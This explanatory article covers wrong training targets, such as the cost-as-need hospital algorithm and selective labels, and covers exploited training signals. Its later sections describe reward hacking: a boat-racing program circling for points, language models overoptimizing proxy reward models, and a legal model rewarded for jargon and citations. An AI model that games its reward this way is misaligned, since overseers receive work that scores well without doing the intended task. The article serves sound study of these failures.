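# Wrong training targets and exploited training signals in supervised and self-supervised learning

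## What lies between what designers want and what a supervised model learns?

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program learns from examples that come with answers. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a patient's medical record, with a label, which is the output the program ought to produce for it. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs come close to the labels. People then run the trained program, called a model, on inputs that nobody has labelled. Designers usually want the labels only as a means of getting some job done, and that job is the intended task, whether or not anyone has written it down. Getting from the intended task to a finished model takes a series of choices, any of which can go wrong. The faults look much alike from outside because in each case the model does something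 its designers did not want.

An example from American health care shows the whole chain. Health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, additional primary care appointments and similar help. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use prediction models to decide whom to offer a place. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that one such model, used across the country and built in a way typical of the industry, underrated the needs of Black patients.

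### From the intended task to a label

A health system wants to enrol the patients who will benefit most. This is a causal question, because it depends on how each patient would fare with the extra nurse and without, and nobody can observe both. Obermeyer and colleagues describe how health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which reduces the problem to forecasting need. That assumption may be fine, but if some of the sickest patients are past the point where better coordination helps, even a perfect forecast of need would allocate places badly.

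No database records need, but insurance claims are recorded with dollar amounts, so the developers trained the model to predict future health care costs. Cost is a proxy for need, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

Developers often choose proxies like this by starting from the data they have. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. They found that people start with existing records, try a target, check how well a model predicts it, and swap or combine targets until the result seems good enough. One interviewee used a cut-off of 0.7 on a standard measure of ranking accuracy (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) to decide whether a project should go ahead. But participants often accepted a target that captured the concept only roughly if it kept the system simple or cheap.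 This approach favours labels that are easy to predict, which may not be the ones that capture the intended concept.

*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) suggests that designers ask what the labels in the data reflect, what they were intended to reflect, and how that differs from what the people relying on the model want. In the hospital case, the labels reflect the claims on file, the designers meant them to reflect the cost of a patient's care, and the hospital wants to know who will be ill. Billing errors make the claims differ from the actual cost of care. Cost is also an imperfect measure of illness because some patients who are ill cannot get to a doctor, and correcting the billing errors would not fix that.

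### From a population to a training set

Training examples come from a particular place and time. Obermeyer and colleagues studied primary care patients enrolled in risk-based contracts at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, about 71% of whom had commercial insurance. A model trained on those records could do badly at a rural clinic where few patients have any insurance, even if every label were correct, because the clinic's patients differ from those in the data. Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that data representing Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and that data from Boston thirty years ago probably do not represent Boston now.

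Even when developers sample from the right population, the sample is finite. The main sample in the hospital study had 49,618 patients, which is plenty for common illnesses. But a rare disease might appear in only eight of them, and if those eight happened to have low medical costs that year, a model could learn that the disease costs little to treat.

Developers also choose a model's inputs, and an input can predict the label for reasons they don't want the model to rely on. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke-risk model that used insurance claims from the previous year. Colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These aren't relevant to strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care, so the model may work less well for people who use little.

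### The loss and the optimizer

Training needs a number for how bad an output is. The function that supplies it is the loss. For models that output probabilities the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that turned out to be correct:

$$\ell = -\ln p(\text{correct label})$$

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the developers turn cost into a yes-or-no label for whether a patient will be among the most expensive next year. The model gives one patient an 80% chance of "yes", and the answer is yes, so the loss is $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$. It gives a second patient the same 80%, but the answer is no. The model gave "no" only a 20% chance, so the loss is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$, and the average over the two patients is about 0.92. Confident mistakes produce a much larger loss. If the model had put 99% on "yes" for the second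 patient, the loss would have been 4.61. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true probabilities.

The hospital cares about who gets a place, so the number of wrong decisions would be a more natural measure than cross-entropy. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that trainers avoid this count, known as the zero-one loss, because minimizing it is computationally intractable in general, even for very simple models. The count also gives the training procedure no direction to follow, since a tiny change in a parameter almost never changes the number of mistakes. Cross-entropy is a smooth substitute, and practitioners mostly find out by trial and error how well it works.

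Averaging the loss over all examples can also underweight the errors that matter most. In the system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor for a decision. An average over all patients gives no extra weight to ranking patients correctly near those cutoffs. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives a starker example from self-driving cars, in which two models imitate human drivers. One is slightly better at predicting how people steer on wide, empty roads, and the other is much better at avoiding rare hazards. Because wide roads dominate the data, the first model can have the lower loss while being far more dangerous.

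What turns a loss into a model is the optimizer, and nearly all modern systems use some version of gradient descent. Start with arbitrary parameter values. Pick a training example at random, compute the model's output and its loss, and work out for each parameter whether nudging it up would raise or lower that loss, and how steeply. This list of slopes is the gradient. Move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then pick another example and do it again, perhaps millions of times. In symbols, with $w$ for the parameters, $\alpha$ for the step size and $f(x_i; w)$ for the model's output on input $x_i$,

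$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha \, \nabla_w \, \ell\big(f(x_i; w_t),\, y_i\big).$$

In practice each step usually averages over a small batch of examples, which makes the direction less erratic.

The training procedure can stop too early or settle on a mediocre model. A less obvious problem is that many different models fit any finite training set equally well but disagree about new inputs, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Which of these models the hospital gets depends on optimizer details that no one chose with patients in mind.

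### Labels from the data, and scores instead of labels

Labelling is slow and expensive. Self-supervised learning avoids it by taking the labels from the data itself, but otherwise works like supervised learning. Language models are the best-known example. Each document is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The label is the token that did come next, and the loss is again cross-entropy. A library of raw text thus becomes a training set with billions of labelled examples.

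Researchers have often trained image models on pretext tasks, whose answers nobody needs but which might force a model to learn useful features. *A Survey on Self-supervised Learning* (Gui, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes several. In one, a program turns each photograph by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the network predicts which turn was applied. The loss for a photograph is the average of four cross-entropy terms, one per turn, so a network that gives all four turns equal probability scores $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$. In another, the network receives only the lightness of a picture and predicts its colours. Developers then reuse the trained network for the task they care about, such as finding objects in a scene, usually after further training on labelled data. Because the program generates the rotation labels, no human annotator can get them wrong, but developers are still assuming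 that a network will learn useful features by telling rotations apart.

Reinforcement learning doesn't use labels. The model produces an output or a series of actions and receives a score, called the reward. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one, and 0 for any other. This reward doesn't identify the right move on, say, turn twelve. The model has to try different moves, and training makes the ones that led to high scores more likely.

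Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write pre-training on text, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as one problem, minimizing an expected loss. In reinforcement learning, the loss is the negative reward. This formula is correct, but it leaves out a difference in what the learner receives. A model learning from given labels, such as the next year's cost in a claims record, gets the same labels whatever it predicts. When a model learns from scored outputs, only the outputs it produces get a reward, so changing the model changes which outputs are scored.

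### Three losses and the distance between them

A little notation makes it possible to locate a fault in the chain. Let $f$ be a model and $\ell$ the loss on a single case. Write $D$ for the distribution from which the training examples come, with labels $y$ as the data record them. Write $D^*$ for the cases the designers care about, with labels $y^*$ as the designers would want them. Then

$$L_{\text{int}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y^*) \sim D^*}\big[\ell(f(x), y^*)\big]$$

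$$L_{\text{pop}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim D}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{train}}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the whole distribution. These are the intended loss, the population loss and the training loss. Statisticians know the last two as risk and empirical risk. Only the training loss is a number that anyone can simply compute. Developers estimate the population loss from held-out examples, and the intended loss often has no data behind it at all.

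Adding and subtracting $L_{\text{pop}}$ gives

$$L_{\text{int}}(f) - L_{\text{train}}(f) = \underbrace{\big[L_{\text{int}}(f) - L_{\text{pop}}(f)\big]}_{\text{target part}} + \underbrace{\big[L_{\text{pop}}(f) - L_{\text{train}}(f)\big]}_{\text{sampling part}}$$

This holds by definition for every model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls the second half a tautology and uses it to isolate the generalization gap. Suppose the patient model has a training loss of 0.30, a population loss of 0.35 and an intended loss of 0.60. The intended loss exceeds the training loss by 0.30, of which 0.05 comes from sampling and 0.25 from the target. A bigger sample of the same kind of records can reduce the 0.05, but it gives no reason to expect the 0.25 to change.

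Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two invented engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, so she collects many more pictures of women, and the problem eases. Her colleague's hiring model rates women as less suitable than men. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and new data from the same source are rated the same way. The hiring model is a clear case of a wrong target that more data cannot fix. The smile detector is not purely a case of sampling error, because the new pictures also changed the mix of the data.

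For a model fixed in advance, the sampling part shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. But training produces a model by lowering the loss on those same examples, so the training loss makes the model look better than it is. Classical theory can still bound the gap if the class of candidate models is not too flexible. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that modern deep networks are so flexible that these bounds become vacuous, but that such networks often do well on new data even after fitting the training set perfectly.

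The target part has no comparable theory, and it can grow while everything measurable improves. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, revisited the hospital problem using a synthetic version of the patient data that Obermeyer's group had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 inputs including past spending and demographics, and the other on 128 inputs describing current health. Extra inputs generally help a model predict the label it trains on, but the model with fewer inputs found more of the patients who went on to have three or more chronic diseases, at every programme size tested. Having three or more chronic diseases is also only a stand-in for need, though surely a closer one than cost.

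As defined here, the target part covers a wrong population as well as wrong labels, because $D$ and $D^*$ can differ even where every label is right. A small distance does not make a model good, since a model that always gives the same answer has almost no sampling part and is nearly useless. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give the standard account of why a trained model falls short of the best possible population loss. The model class may be too limited (approximation error), the sample may be too small or unrepresentative (estimation error), or the optimizer may stop short (optimization error). Misspecification is a further error that would remain even if all three were zero.

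A training target can differ from the intended task, in which case a model that matched the target perfectly would still fail at the task. Training can also find and reinforce a behaviour that scores well only because the score contains an error. Van Roy combines the two failures in the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The king specifies his wishes badly, the genie optimizes what he specified, and Van Roy calls the outcome reward hacking. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua separate the two, distinguishing proxies that a learner actively exploits from proxies that are merely incomplete or mistaken. It is not obvious whether three familiar problems in supervised and self-supervised learning belong to the first failure, the second, both or neither. These are overfitting, where a model fits accidents of its sample; shortcuts, where it learns a rule that works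 on the training distribution but fails under the conditions that matter; and flaws in the data used for pretraining.

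## When is the training target itself wrong?

A training target is misspecified if a learner with unlimited data, unlimited flexibility and an optimizer that always reaches the optimum would still fail at the intended task. Such a failure can only come from the target.

In the notation for the three losses, let $f_{\text{pop}}$ be whichever function has the lowest population loss, and $f_{\text{int}}$ whichever has the lowest intended loss. The price of training on the wrong target is

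$$\Delta = L_{\text{int}}(f_{\text{pop}}) - L_{\text{int}}(f_{\text{int}})$$

Suppose that 60% of patients with a certain record will need help, but the labels mark only 30% of them as needing it. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so a perfect learner trained on these labels outputs 0.3. Its average loss on the actual outcomes is $-0.6\ln 0.3 - 0.4\ln 0.7 \approx 0.865$, while a model that output 0.6 would average 0.673. Training on more records labeled this way wouldn't reduce the difference of 0.192. The other 0.673 would remain even with correct labels, because the record doesn't determine which patients will need help.

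A training target is misspecified when its labels err in one direction for some kinds of case. Random errors don't always cause this. If clerks mistype costs at random, too high as often as too low, and the errors cancel out, a perfect learner that predicts the average cost still gets it right. Errors in one direction can arise when designers use a different quantity as a stand-in, which makes the label a proxy. Designers may also have accurate records of the right quantity, but from conditions other than those the decision concerns. Or the people and instruments that supply the labels may err consistently in one direction. People who write web text can do this too, and a language model trained on that text can learn to imitate their false statements.

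"Label bias" is a common name for these problems, but its definition varies. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses it to mean using a biased proxy in place of the ideal target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use it for any systematic error in measuring the outcome. Eran Tal's *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* reserves it for labels that don't match the facts they were meant to record, and adds another term for labels that record the facts accurately but still mislead.

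### Cost in place of illness

The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 is the classic case of a proxy label. According to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, the health services company Optum sold it. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The model predicted a patient's costs for the next year from one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It also used age and sex, but not race.

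Obermeyer's group compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later spending and their health. The model predicted spending well. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment in the care programme was automatic, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

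The reason is that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients can still struggle to get transport, time off work or childcare. The researchers also point to discrimination by doctors and lower trust in the health system. A better cost predictor would not have helped, because even a perfect one ranks a patient who will cost less below an equally ill patient who will cost more.

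To gauge the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients just above the cutoff for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those enrolled automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models in the same way on different labels, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

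| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Doctors reviewed many of the scores before anyone joined the programme, but their review corrected little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if the health system had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

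The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company kept the inputs and the training procedure but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Because only the label had changed, this is strong evidence that the original label was the problem. However, this was a trial on the company's data, and in 2019 a better version for general use was still being planned.

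Whether cost was the wrong target depends on what the programme was for. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that saving money was part of its purpose, which makes cost a reasonable choice. But they point out that such programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and raise spending on things like primary care. Even a health system that cared only about savings might therefore have done better by predicting avoidable costs.

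Later work, including the comparison of inputs by Zanger-Tishler's group, has used the case as a benchmark. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a method that identified the biased cost label from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. The result is encouraging, but the method needs candidate labels to compare, so someone must already have considered measuring illness.

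### Accurate records of the wrong situation

In the 1990s Rich Caruana worked on models for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. As Tal retells it, a neural network trained on records of who had died predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86 (the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random one who survived). But a simpler program trained on the same data learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The likely cause was that doctors often sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that followed the model would have given asthmatics the lowest priority for admission.

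The labels contained no mistake, because the records of deaths were right. For a patient with features $x$, what they teach a model is

$$P(\text{death} \mid x) = \sum_i P(i \mid x)\, P(\text{death} \mid x, i)$$

where $i$ runs over the treatments a patient might get. A doctor deciding whom to admit wants to compare patients under the same treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia die under ordinary care and 5% die in intensive care, and that 90% of them go to intensive care. Then 6.5% die overall. If other patients nearly all get ordinary care and 10% of them die, a perfect learner rates the asthmatics as safer, though under ordinary care they are twice as likely to die.

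Tal calls this mismatch *target specification bias*. Decision makers usually want to know what would happen under counterfactual conditions, such as equal care for everyone, but records show only what happened under the care doctors chose for each patient. More records from the same hospital would show the same pattern because its doctors would still treat asthmatics first, and cleaner labels wouldn't help either. The improved label in the cost case probably has some of this problem too, since flare-ups of a chronic condition depend partly on how well doctors have managed it.

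A randomized trial could in principle supply the missing information, but it would mean withholding intensive care from asthmatics. So the argument is best read as being about more data of the same kind. Tal proposes that designers and doctors state what they want to hold equal, then use medical knowledge and causal inference to estimate how far the records depart from it.

A related problem arises when labels exist only for cases somebody chose to investigate. A bank, for instance, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) lists examples in credit, hiring, child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how this can mislead even a perfect learner. It studies acute coronary syndrome, a sudden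 loss of blood flow to the heart, which doctors confirm with an invasive test. Some forms show up on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and others may not. When the ECG looks normal, doctors order the invasive test only if something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms.

Some made-up numbers show what follows. Say 10% of patients have a form that never shows on the ECG. Among patients with normal ECGs, doctors test 80% of those who have this hidden form and 10% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, the odds of hidden disease among the tested are

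$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.8}{0.1} \approx 0.89$$

which is a probability of 47%. Among the untested it is about 2%. Patients with abnormal ECGs nearly all get the test, so 10% of them have the hidden form whether tested or not, and say another 20% have a form that the ECG does reveal. A model that matches the tested patients' labels perfectly will rate a normal ECG (47%) as more dangerous than an abnormal one (30%). Among untested patients the true order is the reverse.

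Schubert and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation that used exact probabilities instead of a fitted model, so a shortage of data could not have caused it. Reweighting the tested patients did not prevent the reversal when the weights depended only on the ECG. Reweighting with the true probabilities of testing prevented it, but those probabilities depend on information that the model is not given.

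### Labellers who err in one direction

Doctors grade the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays, and a model can be trained to reproduce their grades. Slides from the National Academies compare this with training a model to predict the pain that patients report. Some groups of patients report more pain than others whose knees have the same grade, and doctors have often concluded that the cause lies outside the knee. A model trained to predict reported pain from the X-rays alone accounted for much of the difference. The X-rays evidently contained signs of pain that the standard grade doesn't capture, so a model that reproduced the grades perfectly would have missed them too.

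Instrument readings can also be biased. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Differences in skin characteristics have produced systematic racial bias in their readings, so averaging more readings would not remove it.

### Choosing a target because it predicts well

The data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed weighed five things in a target: validity, simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources it needed. Predictability has an advantage because software can measure it, whereas nobody can compute validity in the same way when the data lack the quantity designers really want.

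In a controlled study, *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) examined how 48 participants chose proxy targets for a modelling goal, using software that let them try out candidates quickly. The software could recommend targets by their relevance to the goal, by how well a model predicted them, or by both. Quick prototyping helped participants explore more efficiently, but it also tended to strengthen what the researchers call "performance bias", a preference for targets that models predict well even when they don't fit the goal. Participants showed this bias even without recommendations. Showing them an estimate of each target's relevance reduced it.

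It is sensible to give some weight to predictability when choosing a target. Guo and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors would like a warning twelve hours ahead, but the early signs are sparse, and a reliable warning three hours ahead may be more useful than an unreliable one twelve hours ahead.

Performance bias is arguably a form of exploitation by the designers. They use predictive accuracy to score candidate targets, but accuracy overrates some irrelevant targets, and a search through the candidates finds them. The same pressure can act on a whole industry. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used health-risk algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. A company that had switched to predicting illness would presumably have scored worse.

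Someone sets the labels before training starts, and the model only fits them, so the model itself exploits nothing. Comparing the designers to an optimizer is also loose, because they knew the goal and could have given it more weight, whereas an optimizer uses only its score. Exploitation in this extended sense may explain how designers came to choose a bad target, but the resulting problem for the model is target misspecification.

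### If no target is exactly right

Tal accepts that no training target exactly matches what designers want, but argues that the category of misspecified targets can still distinguish some supervised models from others. Tal's example comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The official second is defined as a certain number of periods of the radiation from an undisturbed caesium atom. No laboratory has such an atom, and the best atomic clocks tick at slightly different rates. Metrologists estimate how far each clock departs from the definition and report the uncertainty, rather than concluding that every clock is equally wrong.

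For training targets, $\Delta$ is therefore probably never exactly zero, and what matters is the size and direction of the errors. The heart study shows how bad these errors can get. Schubert and colleagues trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone the invasive test. The label was whether doctors went on to reopen or bypass an artery. Among tested patients, the models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, their AUCs for predicting serious cardiac events within 30 days were between 0.38 and 0.48, worse than guessing.

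Changing the label made a large difference. On the same untested patients, models trained to recognize three kinds of heart attack had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.31. Among the tenth of patients with the lowest risk scores from the angina model, 34.3% had a serious event, against 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores. All four models were trained on the same group of patients in Chongqing with the same procedure, so the choice of label is the most likely explanation. Serious events are only a rough proxy for missed disease, but that alone seems unlikely to reverse the ranking.

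Designers can also use the direction of an error to decide which inputs to leave out. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues consider two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on how much crime people commit, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. A model trained on arrests will correctly give this person a higher chance of being arrested again, but an estimate of their future crime should be lower than the other person's. For a simple class of models, the paper proves that designers should leave out an input if its correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs when the other inputs are held fixed.

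Applying this rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome, and nobody has a full record of who commits crimes. The researchers therefore simulated offending under different assumptions, and whether the neighbourhood helped or hurt depended on the assumption. Designers in that position may have good reason to think their target is wrong but be unable to say by how much.

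## What does it mean for an optimizer to exploit a gap in its signal?

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The program's designers wanted it to race, but it earned points for collecting power-ups, so it learned to drive in circles picking them up instead of following the track. The case has become a standard example of reward hacking, the usual name for exploitation in reinforcement learning.

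The hospital model's misleading labels were in its training data from the start, but nobody gave the boat program an example of circling. The program found circling by trying different actions, and because circling earned points, training made it more common.

### When two rewards rank behaviours differently

The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ collects on average. A proxy reward is hackable if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

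$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Suppose the boat gets 1,200 points by circling and 1,000 by finishing the race. The reward is hackable because circling earns more points even though the designers prefer racing.

Leaving something out of a reward doesn't always make it hackable. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns 1 while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it omits the kitchen, it never gives a worse result a higher score than a better one.

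Unhackable proxies are very rare when a program can vary its behaviour continuously. The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It requires the set of policies to contain an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in action probabilities. If neither the proxy nor the true reward rates every policy the same, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't help, because that set also contains an open set.

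The reason is easiest to see with policies that can choose at random between two other policies at the start and then follow the chosen one throughout. Take one policy that scores highest on both the proxy and the true reward, and another that scores lowest on both. Suppose a third policy does as well on the proxy as a mixture that follows the best policy 70% of the time and the worst policy otherwise, but only as well on the true reward as a 30% mixture. Switching from a 50% mixture to the third policy then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. This can be avoided only if every policy matches the same mixture under both rewards, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

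If there are only finitely many policies, and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has a proxy that is unhackable and informative but does not rank the policies in exactly the same way.

The definition covers any disagreement in ranking, so it does not separate a wrong target from an exploited one. Filling the hospital's care programme with the most expensive patients ranks higher on cost than filling it with the sickest, but the order reverses when ranked by need, so cost is hackable as a stand-in for need. Yet the labels already contained that disagreement, so no optimizer had to search for it. An unhackable proxy can also be the wrong target. The cleaning robot, for example, can earn the full reward for the attic and bedroom while leaving the kitchen dirty.

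Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. Because it is symmetric, it also counts behaviours with a low proxy reward and a high true one. These are much less worrying, and training is unlikely to produce a large benefit that nobody intended. A hackable reward also need not lead to hacking. They cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues built flawed rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimizing them led to hacking in five. Exploitation requires both an error that favours some behaviour and a training process that reaches that behaviour and reinforces it.

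### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Scott Garrabrant, later working with David Manheim, divided it into four forms according to why the measure fails.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a score $U$ is the true quality $V$ of an answer plus independent noise $Z$ that averages zero, and that both are normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case reduces to

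$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \big(u - \mathbb{E}[V]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality averages 0 and the noise varies as much as the quality does, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. On average, the top answers score higher than their true quality, but the highest-scoring answer is still the best choice.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Suppose informative answers have a length $L$ of 300 words and a value $V$ of 10 points, while uninformative ones have a length of 100 words and a value of 4 points. Picking the longer of two existing answers works well because $\mathbb{E}[V \mid L = 300] = 10$. But padding an uninformative answer to 300 words leaves its value at 4, so for those answers $\mathbb{E}[V \mid \text{do}(L = 300)] = 4$, where "do" means someone set the length.

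In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization pushes the score beyond the range where it tracked quality. Let $L$ be an answer's length in hundreds of words and $V = L - L^2/10$ its quality. Among answers of up to 200 words, longer ones are better, so a scorer trained on them may learn to reward length. Quality peaks at 500 words and falls back to zero at 1,000, while the score keeps rising.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone with a different goal who knows about the score. Suppose a grader approves answers that cite a source. Half of all answers do, and 90% of those are accurate, compared with 40% of the rest. Writers who are paid for each approval learn the rule and add a citation to everything. Now only 65% of cited answers are accurate, and the grader can no longer use citations to tell which ones.

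Under the regressional formula, expected quality never falls as the score rises. If it does fall, the noise must have a different distribution from the one the formula assumes, or another form of Goodhart's law must be involved. Gao and colleagues looked for such a fall in language models. They also count overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law.

### A true score that rises and then falls

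Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which of two answers a person will prefer and scores each answer. Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its comparisons. Finally, they optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

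The researchers optimized against the proxy using best-of-$n$ sampling, which picks the answer that the proxy scores highest out of $n$ written by the language model, and reinforcement learning, which, unlike best-of-$n$, changes the language model's parameters. They measured how far each method moved the answers from where they started using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-$n$ it is about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 for a thousand samples.

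The proxy score kept rising under both methods, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that improvement tapers off. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would be at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples, and samples beyond that would make the answers worse. The researchers chose this curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed its predictions for $n$ up to $60{,}000$.

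Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so they were more robust to optimization. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to extremal Goodhart. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, although two sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

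The experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want. If the two differed, people's choices would be the wrong target, however well the proxy learned to predict them.

### Newer measurements

The same pattern appears when a language model grades answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions using a weaker judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

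A fixed difference in leniency between the two judges would shift one curve by a constant, so it can't explain why one curve fell while the other rose. Yang and colleagues concede that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed. They also hid a random selection of criteria from the reward at each step. With about half hidden, the stronger judge's scores late in training were 2 points higher on medicine and 7 points higher on science. This suggests that the model had been exploiting criteria that were always part of the reward, though the decline shrank and did not disappear.

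An optimizer can exploit a gap in its signal without first raising the true score. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal reasoning model with a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scored outputs, while the true reward stayed near zero.

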